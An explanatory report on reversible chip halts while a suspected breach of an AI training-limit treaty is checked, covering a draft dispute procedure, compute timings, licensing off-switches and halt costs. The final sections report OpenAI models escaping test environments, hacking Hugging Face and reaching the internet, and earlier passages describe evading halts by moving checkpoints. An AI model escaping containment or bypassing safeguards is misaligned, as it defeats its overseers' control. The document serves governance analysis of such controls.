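# Reversible interim measures while a suspected AI violation is checked

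## What an interim measure is and when it would be used

If states ever agree to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI), some will eventually suspect others of cheating. One possible response is an interim measure, a temporary restriction that a state or an international body imposes on suspicion, before any finding. Its purpose is to keep the situation from changing while someone checks the evidence. Examples are an order to switch off the chips in a data centre for two weeks while inspectors read its logs, or a hold on a shipment of chips. International courts similarly make provisional orders before they decide a dispute.

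In a hypothetical case, two countries have agreed to ban large training runs. One has declared a data centre and told the other that its chips only run finished models to answer customers' questions. Then traffic between the chips triples over a weekend, and the building's power draw, which used to fall every night, stays level. Training needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so the other government has reason to worry. But a test of new network equipment or a big scientific simulation could look much the same from outside, so these changes don't prove a violation.

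A government that suspects a violation in another country has two obvious options, and both are bad. If it waits for proof, the AI training may finish, and the trained model is a file that someone can copy and take elsewhere. If it sabotages or bombs the data centre and the suspicious activity turns out to have been a network test, it has attacked another country over a false alarm. That country may then hit back harder, and the conflict may escalate. Proposed interim measures are meant to give the government something it can do on the first day and will not regret if its suspicion is wrong.

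An interim measure has three defining properties:

- It acts before a finding, so the evidence needed to start it falls short of proof.
- It is reversible. Whoever imposed it can lift it, and the restricted party then regains what it had, apart from the time lost.
- It depends on a check, such as an inspection or a handover of logs, and the result of the check ends it.

An interim measure differs from a sanction because it depends on a check. A halt to chip sales could be either. A sanction punishes a violation that has already been found, and it usually lasts until the offender changes its conduct. If the halt is an interim measure, it ends when the inspectors report. If no inspection takes place, it becomes a sanction imposed without a finding, and the state subject to it has no way to clear itself.

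Sabotage and air strikes are not reversible, because the damage remains if the suspicion proves wrong. Some other acts are partly reversible. For example, a navy that seizes a cargo of chips can return them, but they would be worth much less after a year in a warehouse.

### Why the measures act on chips

A training run is the continuous computation that produces or improves an AI model. The computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers measure a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Running the finished model for users is called inference.

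*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, the ceiling on further training is 10²³ FLOP. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans because its staff expect such a system to cause human extinction. Their limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They call their numbers guesses, and they chose low ones because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

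Satellites can't detect FLOP, so a limit on FLOP has to be enforced through something physical. Chips are a better target than data or algorithms, which people can copy or carry in their heads. Chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Their supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML builds the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

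Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their draft nonetheless requires any cluster of more than 16 to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. They calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cheat who stays within the 16-chip limit therefore can't get close to the ceiling in useful time. Going faster takes far more chips, which others have some chance of finding. Once they are found, switching them off stops the run, even if a violation has not yet been proven.

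However, restricting chips gives only partial control over AI development. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year as algorithms improve, so a fixed limit on computation becomes less restrictive over time. Researchers can also look for better algorithms using few chips, so suspending chip use would do little against a violation of that kind. The draft restricts such research separately.

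Chip monitoring would also produce most of the suspicions. Under the draft, operators declare what their chips are doing, the monitoring staff can re-run a declared job to see whether it matches, and each country updates its register of chips at least every 90 days. Employees can report violations through protected channels. Any of these can reveal a discrepancy with an innocent cause. A re-run may differ because of a software update, or a register may list too few chips because somebody left out the broken ones, which the draft counts as working until their destruction is certified.

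### How one draft agreement handles a suspicion

Scher and colleagues wrote out a full procedure for disputes. At the top of their agreement stands an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, coordinates the monitoring. A suspicion moves through these stages:

1. A party notifies the country it suspects and shares its concern with the Council and the head of the inspectorate. The suspected country must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
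2. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Council, which may ask the inspectorate to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions or recommend a solution.
3. The accuser can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a named site. The Council must approve it by consensus.
4. Once the Council has called the inspection, the host country has 24 hours to grant access. Meanwhile officials may keep the site under surveillance and inspect people and vehicles that leave it.
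5. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can impose more monitoring or restrictions, require the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Nobody is obliged to stop training until the last stage. In the hypothetical case, the chips could keep running while the suspected government wrote its answer, the Council deliberated and the inspectors travelled. The surveillance during the 24 hours before access comes closest to an interim measure. It might catch someone driving away with the evidence, but it does not stop the computation.

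The drafters modeled this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a clarification. They cut that to five and wrote that even five might prove too long. They hope the process is "fast enough for parties to wait for rulings" before resorting to Protective Actions, so they rely on speed instead of requiring a halt in the meantime. But the deadlines bind only the suspected country, and the Council has none for approving an inspection or reaching a finding.

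The consensus rule is a bigger obstacle. If Washington suspects Beijing, Beijing has to agree to the inspection of its own site and later to the finding against it, and vice versa. The draft doesn't require a Council member to step aside in its own case. It does provide for independent verification, in which both countries can use their own intelligence services and are entitled to everything the inspectorate collects. That may well convince one government that the other has committed a violation, but it doesn't lead to a formal finding. *Article X* of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead lets a majority of the Council approve an inspection. A majority of a two-member Council is still both members, so this change helps only if the Council is larger. The procedure looks much more workable against a third country, which has no seat on the Council.

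The Protective Actions work differently. They include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy hardware. A single state may take them on "credible evidence", without a finding by the Council, which reviews them afterwards. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It has to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties agree not to treat the action as a provocation. The drafters' list of precedents includes Stuxnet, the software with which the United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010.

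The draft's threshold for force is lower than it first appears, because under a definition near the start, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is assumed to be an attempt to create superintelligence. Credible evidence of an oversized training run is therefore also credible evidence of such an attempt, which justifies sabotage. If the evidence was wrong, the Council can reprimand the state that acted, but the article on Protective Actions does not require that state to replace what it destroyed.

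A visa ban does not stop a training run, and trade restrictions take months to have an effect. A government whose request for an inspection is vetoed can apply slow pressure or use force, but the draft gives it no agreed way to have the chips kept idle for two weeks while the dispute continues.

The text contains other powers to halt activity, which arguably narrow this gap, but they sit outside the dispute procedure. The inspectorate can pause an approved training run that shows worrying capabilities, and it must have chips switched off when it cannot verify their use. Declared data centres would be monitored continuously, so an anomaly at one might well trigger this second power. A country that discovers an oversized run must halt it, although that can only sensibly apply to runs on its own soil. The accuser is not entitled to invoke these powers, and any Council member, including the accused,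 can veto the inspectorate's decisions.

There may be a good reason the draft omits halts on suspicion. If two rivals could halt each other's data centres by raising a concern, they would be tempted to do it often. The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, presumably to prevent such harassment, and a halt burdens its target more than an inspection does. Any interim measure would need a similar safeguard.

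### No agreement with these powers is in force

All of this is still only a proposal. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no AI agreement in force that lets one state demand a halt or an inspection in another.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The channel has no enforcement or verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), and was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again that month in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written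 statement recorded this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement between countries. Any interim measure would depend on checking, which is still a research subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries on verification.

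Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that asks for internal controls and outside audits. The accord creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

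Companies have halted work voluntarily. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet, and said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, published by Business Standard, reports both halts. Each company chose its own timing and its own terms for restarting, and no agreement gave another government the right to request the halt or verify it.

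## How fast a violation runs and how slowly it is checked

A government that suspects a prohibited training run in another country has to act before the run finishes, whereas a company pausing its own training can choose when to do it. The time the government has depends mostly on how many chips the run uses.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week (7.3 days) to perform 10²² FLOP, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that speeds up arithmetic, and reach half their peak speed. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The time a run needs to reach a FLOP limit, in seconds, is the limit divided by (number of chips × 10¹⁵).

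| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²³ FLOP (limit for further training of existing models) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) | FLOP done in six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.6 days | 116 days | 5 × 10²² |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 5 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 5 × 10²⁵ |

These times are probably too short for the largest clusters, because it is harder to keep 100,000 chips in step on one job than 1,000. But even at a third of the assumed speed, 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours.

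A violator can break the limit on modifying existing models fastest, because doing so takes only a tenth as much compute as breaking the limit on training new ones. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The drafters saw no way to stop people from using those models, so they tried to stop large modifications instead.

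### How long the check takes

If the accuser uses the draft's five days for clarification and then its 24 hours for access, and the Council decides instantly, six days pass before an inspector enters. In that time, 10,000 chips do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit for new models and roughly what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model it released for anyone to download. The same cluster passes the limit within the 36 hours the suspected country has to acknowledge the complaint.

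The accuser can skip the clarification and request an inspection as soon as it has credible information, which shortens the fixed delay to 24 hours. Since 10,000 chips need 28 hours for the run, the Council would have less than four hours to approve the request, even if the accuser noticed the run the moment it started. There is no deadline for approval, and the cluster can do another 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP each further day the Council deliberates.

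In practice the accuser will notice late. Suppose the hypothetical data centre whose traffic tripled over a weekend holds 10,000 chips. By Monday morning they will have done about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run will have crossed the limit before the other government can complain. If the data centre holds 1,000 chips, more than nine days will remain before the run crosses the limit, enough for the six-day procedure and a few days of argument in the Council.

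The six-day delay applies to sites without inspectors. At declared data centres, people with standing access to the chips would at first do the monitoring, and American and Chinese inspectors in the building would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP in writing, so a check could begin within hours. But the draft allows foreign inspectors less access at facilities that matter to national security, and undeclared sites have no inspectors. The long delay therefore applies where a rival would have most reason to worry.

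An undeclared site also has to be found before it can be checked. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Public sources don't fill the gap. The research organisation Epoch AI surveyed only large facilities and identified the sites that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It linked 15.7 million chips to an owner, but that doesn't establish where they are. Intelligence services presumably know more. Still, the hidden clusters that satellites can detect are about the size at which a run can finish before the procedure does. A run on a smaller cluster leaves more time for a decision, but it may continue for weeks or months before anybody suspects it.

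### How much a crossed limit matters

The drafters set the 10²⁴ FLOP limit low, partly as a buffer against better algorithms, so crossing it does not by itself produce a dangerous model. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 chips would need 116 days to reach that level and 100,000 would need 11.6 days. The six-day procedure would be fast enough in both cases, as long as somebody noticed the run early.

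But the buffer shrinks as algorithms improve. Suppose the parties cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year to keep pace, as the drafters' estimate implies. After the first cut, 10,000 chips would cross the limit in about nine hours. So a late inspection may be tolerable in the first year of an agreement but much less so in the third.

### The slower clock of overtaking a rival

The second harm is that, when two countries have both paused, one may secretly resume and overtake the country still honoring the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how long the overtaking takes and how long an agreement could survive the threat of it.

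The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it fades as the follower gets closer, and slow research of its own has to do the last stretch. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, and the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

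T = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

Gan's model, in which research speeds up as chips accumulate and AI models improve, gives 12 months for a follower that is six months behind. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them.

The longer both countries comply with the pause, the less time a follower that cheats needs to catch up. Both keep installing chips during the pause, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more chips to use. Catching up takes 12 months if it cheats at the start, 8.61 months if it cheats after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

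The leader can respond in time if

*D* + *ℓ* < T,

where *D* is the detection delay, from the start of the cheating to its discovery, and *ℓ* is the implementation delay, which the leader needs to restart its own development. (If the pause is due to end sooner anyway, the end date replaces the left side.) Suppose the follower cheats a year into a two-year pause and the leader finds out ten months later. Ten months would have been soon enough at the start, when the catch-up time was 12 months. Now it is 8.61, and the follower is already ahead.

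Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to keep such an agreement. Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive without burdening either country more than cooperation benefits it. With the example's values, both conditions can hold only while the leader has at least 6.89 months to respond. That lasts until month 18.9 of the pause if the leader can restart at once, month 14.8 if restarting takes a month, and month 10.9 if it takes two.

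A closer rival leaves less time for checking. With no diffusion and the same six-month lag, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement can't start unless monitoring gets cheaper. Gan calculates that without diffusion, the lag has to be at least 7.3 months against a rival with half the leader's computing power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a real agreement might be close to that minimum. If a country outside the agreement still lacks the chips, the time it needs to build a data centre gives some extra warning. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal.

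The dates depend on made-up national payoffs and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken as the decisive loss, which is debatable. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause temporarily loses its lead but still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. Being overtaken therefore harms the leader only if the follower can make use of its temporary lead.

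### Which delays a halt shortens

An interim halt does not shorten the time before anybody suspects cheating, which is by far the longest delay in Gan's example. At the cheapest level of monitoring that still deters cheating, a finding takes 31 months on average, and a cheat has a 68 per cent chance of catching up undiscovered. The remaining 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, the chance of discovery within the first 12-month window is only about 50 per cent.

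The halt can keep the leader from losing response time between suspicion and proof. Gan's model does not separate suspicion from proof, since every finding in it is true and public, but the distinction is easy to add. If confirming a suspicion takes a month, the leader loses a month of response time, just as if restarting took a month longer. If the suspected chips are off during that month, the follower makes no progress on them, and the leader loses nothing as long as the halt covers all the chips the follower is using for the secret run.

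A halt doesn't make the leader's laboratories restart any faster, although they can prepare while the follower's chips are idle. Unless something also delays deliveries, both countries keep adding chips during the halt, so the catch-up time keeps falling.

At this rate, a halt saves little when the draft procedure runs on schedule. In the example, each month of delay shortens the agreement's life by about four months, so six days shorten it by less than one. A two-month deadlock in the Council would shorten it by about eight, and a halt could help against overtaking mainly by preventing that loss.

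A halt might also give governments a threat they would actually carry out. In the model, the leader can answer cheating only by restarting its own development and so joining the race. The example assumes fairly mild risks, but when Gan uses the scenario's own figures, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Switching off the follower's chips would let the leader respond without racing.

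But Gan models neither such a halt nor false findings, and says that false findings could make cooperation harder. The model therefore can't show how many mistaken halts an agreement could survive. Finke assumes that the parties can't halt each other's training, so little besides reputation holds them to their promises.

### Where a human decision comes too late

If the danger is that a violator will overtake the other parties, officials have months to respond. A Council that settles a complaint within two or three weeks therefore loses little of that time.

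Whether the six-day procedure finishes before a run crosses a compute threshold depends on the size of the cluster. If the accuser notices at once, the procedure finishes before a run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP on clusters of fewer than about 1,900 chips. If the accuser notices two days late, the figure falls to about 1,400. For further training of an existing model, six days are enough only below about 190 chips. On clusters of up to roughly 1,000 chips, inspectors and diplomats can therefore usually deal with a suspected new model before it crosses the limit, and a halt on suspicion is useful mainly if the Council stalls.

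At 10,000 chips, only a same-day decision helps. One official would need authority to order the halt before the Council meets, and the Council could lift it afterwards. The draft already lets the head of the inspectorate change the FLOP limits or the permitted cluster size immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Extending that power to cover a single suspected site would give the agreement an interim measure that works within hours. Carrying out the order need not take long either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once the chips are together in one monitored facility, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point, although the operator may be the party under suspicion.

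With 100,000 chips, a new model crosses the limit in under three hours and a modified old one in 17 minutes. No government can consult its experts, call the other side and agree on a halt in that time. Either the chips have to stop by default when a permission expires or a monitoring signal fails, or staff on site need standing orders to switch them off. The draft lets the inspectorate adopt remote deactivation, but the Council would operate it, by consensus. To stop the largest clusters in time, the parties would have to agree beforehand which readings trigger the shutdown.

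## Suspending chips and what a halt does to a training run

There are three main ways to switch off a suspected cluster. Whoever licenses the chips can stop renewing their permission to run, the chips can contain circuits that stop them without fresh approval, or the operator can cut the power while inspectors make sure it stays off. Only the power cut works on today's chips without modification.

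### Letting an offline licence run out

An offline licence is a cryptographic permission that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out how to add such licences to chips already in use by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. The paper's purpose was to enforce US export controls, but an international inspectorate could use the same mechanism:

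1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip and the number of clock cycles it may run for. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature and checks that it has not used this licence before.
3. The chip counts down as it works. At zero it halts, and it does no more computing until the operator loads another licence.

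To impose a halt, the regulator stops signing new licences. It doesn't need to reach the chip, so the method works in a data centre with no internet connection. To lift the halt, the regulator signs a new licence, and the chip works again once the operator has loaded that licence.

After a regulator refuses to renew a licence, the chip keeps running until its remaining allowance is used up. The paper's example licence covers 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which lasts just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an H100. A regulator that refuses renewal at a random moment would therefore wait three and a half days on average for the chip to stop. But 10,000 H100s can take a new model past the draft agreement's limit in 28 hours. To stop such a run in time, a licence for a cluster that size would have to last less than a day, and one for 100,000 chips less than three hours.

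With short licences, any delay in the paperwork or fault in the connection can stop a lawful run. Petrie would let chips hold several licences to avoid this. But each unused licence delays a halt, so regulators might ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. An agreement could also base licence length on cluster size, so that only the largest sites would need to renew every hour or two.

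Petrie leaves open which regulator should hold the signing key but argues against giving it to the chipmakers, which would have a commercial reason to keep approving their customers. The paper also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds.

Between two rivals, who can impose a halt depends on how many signatures a chip license needs. If both countries must sign, either can halt the other's chips by not signing, but if one signature is enough, the suspected country can license its own chips. It might be better to have three key holders, the two countries and the inspectorate, and require signatures from any two. The accuser could then halt the chips only if the inspectorate agreed, and the suspected country could not block the halt the way a Council member can under the draft.

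Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could develop a fairly robust version of chip licensing in six months and deploy it within a year, including on chips already sold. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the security features this needs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock extra functions in Intel's processors. But a customer buying an extra function is very different from a government trying to keep a secret training run going, and the paper describes research on licensing AI chips as still at an early stage.

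### Building the off-switch into the chip

A firmware lock depends on a few security features that someone with physical possession of the chip might overcome. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposed putting thousands of small security circuits in each new chip. Each circuit performs an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while it has a valid licence. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100.

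These chips are designed to stop unless an authoriser keeps approving them. Nobody can send them a signal to switch off, because they may be in an unknown place with no outside connection. Each circuit generates a random number, and the authoriser signs an approval valid only for that number.

The halt again takes effect when the allowance runs out. The paper suggests licences that last for days, so that an operator who loses the connection has time to restore it. In one calculation, it assumes two renewals a day. With 12-hour licences, 10,000 chips could do at most 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP after their last renewal, less than half the limit for a new model. But they would take less than three hours to pass the lower limit for modifying an existing model.

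The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If an inspectorate had the power cut off, the operator could not restart the chips without a new approval, even after the inspectors had left. In the firmware version, the chip also loses its unused allowance at power-off, but it can restart on a stored licence.

In a licensing system, a halt would become permanent if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and sharing control so that no party can use the keys alone. A design flaw in the circuits could also disable lawful chips. The parties would therefore need to test restarting the chips as carefully as halting them before relying on either.

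For now this is only a design. New chips take years to develop, and replacing old ones takes longer still. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block large training runs, with offline licensing as one of its parts. They acknowledge that the mechanisms that require hardware changes are not ready to deploy. Scher and colleagues expect robust on-chip controls to take another two to five years to develop, and hope that fitting them to existing chips would then take one or two more.

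### Cutting the power under seals and cameras

The simplest method needs no change to the chips. On receiving an order, the operator stops the job and cuts the power to the racks that hold the AI chips. Inspectors confirm from the meters and the temperature that the chips are off, put numbered seals on the switches and point cameras at them. Some inspectors may stay in the building. To lift the halt, inspectors check that the seals are intact and remove them, and the operator turns the power back on.

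If the operator cooperates and inspectors are already on site, suspending the chips could take well under an hour. If the inspectors have to travel, the operator can cut the power before they arrive, but the other government will have no proof of this until the inspectors get there.

Nobody outside the building can keep the chips switched off. A seal on a switch shows that someone has turned it on, but doesn't stop them. The host country can therefore restart the chips in an emergency or in bad faith, but not secretly. Cameras and resident inspectors let others find out within minutes instead of at the next visit.

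Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing. A cluster that is shut down draws no current and gives off no heat, so inspectors don't need to see any data, code or customer records. That matters most at military and intelligence sites, where the draft agreement would give foreign inspectors less access.

The parts of this method already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras at nuclear sites, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. No AI agreement of this kind is in force, so inspectors have not yet had to use these measures at an AI data centre.

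All three methods can be defeated. A state that owns the building and the chips has more time and better access than most security engineers plan for, and even the embedded design is meant mainly to stop well-funded non-state groups. None of the methods affects chips that nobody has found.

### A halt that needs no accusation

Article VII(3) of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires AI hardware to be powered off if the inspectorate judges that its current methods can't give "sufficient assurance" that the hardware is not being used for prohibited activities. This applies even if nobody has done anything suspicious. Inspectors, or another method the inspectorate approves, must then continually verify that the hardware stays off.

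The inspectorate can order a data centre to shut down its chips when monitoring fails, for example because the power meters stop reporting or the operator installs a type of chip that the inspectors can't yet monitor. It doesn't have to claim that anyone has cheated, and a country that suspects a violation doesn't have to reveal how its intelligence services found out about the run. The host country can restore the monitoring without admitting anything. If it disables the monitoring to hide a run, it loses the use of the chips.

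The halt ends when inspectors can again see what the chips are doing, whether or not anyone has settled what they were doing before. This gives an innocent operator a way to end it, since repairing a meter may be quite easy, while proving that no forbidden training took place is hard.

The rule could cover the hypothetical data centre whose traffic tripled over a weekend, even though its meters all work. If the inspectors can't explain the new readings, they arguably can't verify how the chips are being used. The inspectorate could order a halt on that ground without mentioning a violation in its notice. If it did this too often, though, governments would soon treat every such notice as an accusation.

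The one-sentence clause leaves out details an operator would need, including how much assurance is sufficient, how quickly the inspectorate must decide, whether one broken camera would trigger a halt, and what ends the halt. It may have been written for a broader problem. According to the drafters' notes, remote monitoring technology probably has security weaknesses, so chips would need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until the technology matures.

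Two other clauses have clearer rules for lifting a halt. When the inspectorate pauses an approved training run because the model shows worrying abilities, the pause lasts until the inspectorate considers it safe to proceed. When a country discovers and halts an oversized run, the run may resume only with the inspectorate's approval. For Article VII(3), the natural equivalent would be a list of readings that the operator must restore, with a deadline for the inspectorate to confirm them.

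The rule could also shut down a compliant data centre because of a fault in the inspectorate's own equipment, so there should be a short grace period in which an inspector can stand in for the failed device. For 10,000 chips, that period can't be much longer than a few hours. The United States and China could also each use their Council veto to block a shutdown at home. Starting the halt automatically when the signal fails, and letting the Council lift it only by consensus, would prevent this.

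### What happens to the interrupted run

A training run can survive a halt because the computer regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the partly trained model's parameters, the running totals used to adjust them, and the run's place in the training data. When the chips come back on, the operator loads the last checkpoint and continues from there. If the computer saves once an hour, an unannounced stop loses half an hour of work on average, and a planned one loses almost none.

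Developers often stop and resume training runs because large clusters break down often. Meta reported in 2024 that training of its largest Llama 3 model, on a cluster of about 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or between eight and nine times a day. Only 47 of those interruptions were planned. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training. These stops were much shorter than an inspection would be, and a cluster that has been switched off for ten days will probably need more testing before it runs well again, but the model itself doesn't deteriorate during the halt.

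The main cost is the idle chips. Ten thousand chips idle for ten days lose

10,000 × 10 × 24 = 2.4 million chip-hours.

Each dollar on the hourly rental price therefore adds $2.4 million to the bill. Specialised cloud companies typically rented out H100s for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, so the halt would cost $4.8 million to $7.2 million. The price changes with demand, and newer chips cost more. One more day of testing before the restart would add $0.5 million to $0.7 million. The half-hour of lost work is 5,000 chip-hours, worth $10,000 to $15,000.

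The owner's direct loss may be lower than the rental price, which also covers electricity, staff and profit. At the 2025 purchase price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s would have cost about $312 million. Spread evenly over an assumed life of four years, that is $2.1 million for ten days. The halt would save only about $0.2 million in electricity, at 10 megawatts and $80 per megawatt-hour.

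By this estimate, a false alarm costs about 2 per cent of what it would cost to replace the chips after an air strike. The cost grows with the size of the cluster, reaching $48 million to $72 million for 100,000 chips. The parties could afford to compensate the operator from a common fund, and requiring the accuser to pay part of the compensation would discourage frivolous requests.

Money doesn't replace the lost time, however. A company that loses ten days may release its model after a competitor's, and a country that has to halt repeatedly may fall behind. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections in one country every year. If each came with a ten-day halt and all were at the same site, that site would be idle for 200 days. An agreement that attaches halts to inspections would need a much lower limit on halts.

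The checkpoint that makes the halt reversible can also let an operator evade it, by copying the file to another cluster and continuing the run there while the inspectors guard the first one. For approved runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft lets the inspectorate ask for checkpoints, but it also forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data away from the site. The halt should therefore cover the storage as well as the chips, with the checkpoint sealed in place until the inspectors finish. It is also better to stop the job without warning and then shut down the power in an orderly way, because losing half an hour of work matters less than giving the operator time to move the file.

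### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies' voluntary pauses of 2026 show what a long stop involves in practice.

| Pause | What stopped | Conditions for restarting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Some training, for two weeks; its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for longer; research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Review of each job, more secure computing environments, more evidence that the models were aligned | Smaller runs resumed by 18 August, the largest on 28 August |
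| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pre-training for its next flagship model | Stronger safeguards and closer alignment of the model | Delayed until January at the earliest |

The first pause came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller runs and evaluations continued, partly because the company wanted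 to use them to test its safeguards before starting the largest run.

OpenAI restarted its jobs in stages. It reviewed them one by one, and a significant number stayed paused until staff had moved them to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Safety and alignment work moved first. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. An agreement could also release a suspended data centre in stages, starting with the jobs that inspectors can verify most easily.

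The September pause began after the model escaped to the internet on 20 September, the date given in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways out to the live internet, which the company fixed before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. So a leading developer stopped its most advanced training for about as long as the ten-day halt calculated above, and then resumed it.

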